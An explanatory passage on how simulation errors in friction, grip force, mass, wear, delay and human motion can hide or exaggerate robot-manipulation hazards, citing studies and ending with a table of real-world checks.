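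Errors in friction and stiffness can also hide a hazard. *PGDG* (2026), a study of two-armed handling, tested policies trained in simulation in 40 real trials per task and found that unexpected slipping was the main cause of failure. It attributes the slipping to cardboard that gave way at its surface and edges, which lowered the effective friction, while the simulated cardboard stayed rigid. In *Objectives as Policies* (2026), a vision-language model guessed the friction values, and control programs that had succeeded in simulation failed in 8 of 40 hardware runs. One grasp on a 3D-printed cup was stable in simulation but slipped in reality. The researchers had also moved the objects, so friction may not explain all eight failures. Choosing programs that succeed in simulation also tends to favour those that benefit from its errors, including friction that is too high.

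### Grip force in simulation and on the robot

*Tacinf*, the study of robots with touch sensors, reported an almost perfect correlation for success, but grip forces agreed much less well. The researchers told four policies to pick up three objects either "firmly" or "gently". The table gives the mean grip force in newtons, summed over both fingertips and averaged over the four policies.

| Object | Firm, simulated | Firm, real | Gentle, simulated | Gentle, real |
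|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vitasoy box | 26.4 | 15.9 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| Coca-Cola | 7.8 | 9.1 | 4.8 | 7.3 |
| Cookie | 25.2 | 13.0 | 8.1 | 7.6 |

With firm instructions, the simulated grip on the box and the cookie was far stronger than the real one. This error exaggerates the risk of crushing an object and hides the risk of dropping it. One policy gripped the cookie with 25 newtons in simulation and never failed, but on the robot it gripped with under 8 newtons and succeeded in 70% of attempts. With gentle instructions, all four policies squeezed the Coca-Cola 37 to 76% harder on the real robot than in simulation. With a fragile object, a grip that passed the simulated test could have broken it on the robot.

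The real forces are estimates from the sensor manufacturer's software, and the researchers warn that they are suitable only for comparing trends. The comparison also covers only average force, but fragile objects break at peak force. In separate simulated tests, the highest 5% of grip readings averaged about twice the mean force when the robot was told to grip firmly and about three times the mean when it was told to grip gently.

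### Properties that no camera shows

Mass is the simplest hidden property, and benchmarks can get it badly wrong. Chen and colleagues found that a hammer in the simulated benchmark RoboTwin weighed 1 gram, while a real one weighs about 600 grams. On one RoboTwin task, correcting the masses moved the original policy from 21 points behind its faster version to 5 points ahead. Too high a mass can also hide a problem, as in Hickok's simulation, where the bin was so heavy that it didn't move when the robot touched it.

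An object's weight distribution matters too. *Phys2Real* (2025) tested several kinds of policy on a T-shaped block with a metal weight hidden in the top. Most struggled, and only one that received the true centre of mass did well, succeeding 90% of the time. A half-full bottle poses a similar problem, because its centre of mass depends on how much liquid is left and moves as the bottle tilts.

Consider a glass jar of sauce that a scan has reproduced perfectly in shape and colour. A gripper holds the jar from both sides. If each finger presses with force N, friction with coefficient μ can support at most 2μN. To lift a jar of mass m with upward acceleration a, the grip needs

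$$2\mu N \ge m(g+a)$$

where g is gravity, 9.81 m/s². In this invented example, each finger presses with 15 newtons and the arm accelerates upwards at 2 m/s². The simulator treats the jar as empty and dry, but it is full and its sides are wet.

| Jar | Mass | Friction | Force needed | Force available | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the simulator | 0.4 kg | 0.6 | 4.7 N | 18 N | Holds |
| Only the mass corrected | 1.3 kg | 0.6 | 15.4 N | 18 N | Holds |
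| Only the friction corrected | 0.4 kg | 0.3 | 4.7 N | 9 N | Holds |
| In the kitchen | 1.3 kg | 0.3 | 15.4 N | 9 N | Slips |

Errors in a simulated jar's mass and friction would each be harmless alone, so a tester who corrected only one and reran the test would still see a safe grasp. The simulated jar never falls, so a damage detector would find nothing. Li and colleagues could rank policies using rough masses and friction values, but a household needs to know whether a particular policy will drop a particular jar.

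A robot can measure an object's mass by pushing it. In *D-REX* (2026), a robot pushed objects while software adjusted the simulated mass until the simulated movement matched the real movement. The estimates were within 13 grams of the true mass. The study also found that grasping policies did well only when the mass in the test matched the mass in training.

Strength, heat and wear are harder to recover. A simulated glass never breaks unless it has been given a breaking load, and a hot pan handle is the same as a cold one unless the simulator models temperature. SimFoundry guesses a cupboard's hinge from the cupboard's appearance. If a loose screw doesn't show, the simulated door would swing smoothly while the real one sags or comes off in the gripper. All three omissions make the policy look safer than it is.

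### Conditions that test scenes rarely include

**Wet and transparent surfaces.** Peng and colleagues' paired tests changed only colours and positions, so their results give no estimate for a wet worktop. A scan may also fail to capture transparent objects properly. If it missed part of a glass door, a simulated robot could drive straight through the gap. Kadian and colleagues used cardboard obstacles, which were easy for both the camera and the laser scanner to detect, and did not test glass. But when they removed 5% of the small triangles that made up their scanned room, the correlation with reality fell by 23%.

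**Cloth and cables.** X2Real's fastest simulation mode handles only rigid objects, not cloth or other soft materials. A simulator can reproduce a rope or a plush toy quite well if its stiffness has been measured, but someone has to know in advance that the object matters. If the scene omits the charging cable on the worktop, the test cannot show the arm snagging it and pulling down the laptop.

**Worn grippers.** A simulated gripper stays new unless a tester alters it, and *Tacinf* gives indirect evidence that a gripper's condition matters. In its simulated replays of recorded demonstrations, 76% succeeded with the standard gripper and 60% with fingers of a different shape. At a tenth of the usual grip setting, the success rate fell to 36%. *Tacinf* did not study wear, but a worn pad also changes the finger's shape and how well it holds.

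**Camera faults.** A smeared lens or a frozen image would be as easy to simulate as RoboLab's shifted wrist camera, so testers could add these faults without a better physics simulation.

**Control delay.** On *Tacinf*'s robot, the policy took 150 to 200 milliseconds to compute its actions. An arm moving at half a metre per second travels 7.5 to 10 centimetres in that time. A simulator can pause the scene while the policy computes. The delay matters little if nothing else is moving, but it can make the arm stop too late when a child reaches across the table. Chen and colleagues also found that some benchmarks smooth the robot's movements differently from real robots, which hides the jitter that faster-computing policies can add.

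**People.** In *Probing Collision Grounding in Vision-Language Models for Safe Human–Robot Collaboration*, Wang, Xu and Huang (2026) generated 2,940 simulated episodes in which a robot follows a walking person or moves objects beside one. At each step, the simulator records whether the robot is touching the person, and the first touch ends the episode. This is enough to count collisions but not to distinguish a brushed sleeve from a trapped hand. Simulated people also do only what they are programmed to do, which is unlikely to include a toddler grabbing the gripper. Simulation can also overstate the danger when a real person's presence makes a robot more cautious, as Zhu and colleagues found with some AI models.

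Real trials need sensors as well as an observer, because someone who counts collisions by watching video will probably miss some. Wang and colleagues asked vision-language models to classify short clips from these episodes as safe, a collision with the room or a collision with the person. On average, the models recognised only 21% of collisions with the room. A human expert did better overall but was also weakest on these collisions when viewing only the footage from the robot's arm and the person's head, partly because a light contact leaves no visible trace.

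### Which way each error runs

The table sorts the causes by their usual effect on a simulated test and gives a measurement on real equipment that would expose each one.

| Cause | Effect on the test | Real measurement |
|---|---|---|
| **Hides hazards** | | |
| Robot slides along what it hits | Collisions vanish from the score | Log every contact and its peak force with bump or force sensors |
| Object sticks to the gripper, or friction is too high | Drops disappear | Pull on a gripped object with a spring scale until it slips |
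| Mass too low, or fill level ignored | Drops and tipping disappear | Weigh the object full and empty |
| Success depends only on where the object ends up | Knocked objects count as successes | Track the object's whole path |
| No breakage, heat or loose hinges | Damage and burns disappear | Load a spare item until it breaks, measure surface temperature, test the door by hand |
| No liquids, cloth or cables | Spills and snags disappear | Run trials with water and an old cable |
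| No gripper wear or camera faults | Failures of ageing equipment disappear | Repeat trials with worn pads and a smeared lens |
| Simulator waits for the policy | Late stops disappear | Time the arm's stop after a padded obstacle moves into its path |
| People move only as programmed | Unexpected contact disappears | Move a padded dummy with force sensors unpredictably near the arm |
| **Raises false alarms** | | |
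| Collision shapes too coarse for a tight fit | Possible insertions fail | Measure the gap with callipers and repeat the insertion on the robot |
| Flexible parts modelled as rigid | Parts jam that would really slide into place | Press the real part and measure how far it bends |
| False contact pushes objects apart | Completed placements count as failures | Repeat the same placement on the robot |
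| Simulated images look unfamiliar | Policy fails because of the rendering | Run the real arm on simulated images and compare |
| **Can do either** | | |
| Wrong grip force | Too strong hides drops, too weak hides crushing | Have the robot grip a force gauge |
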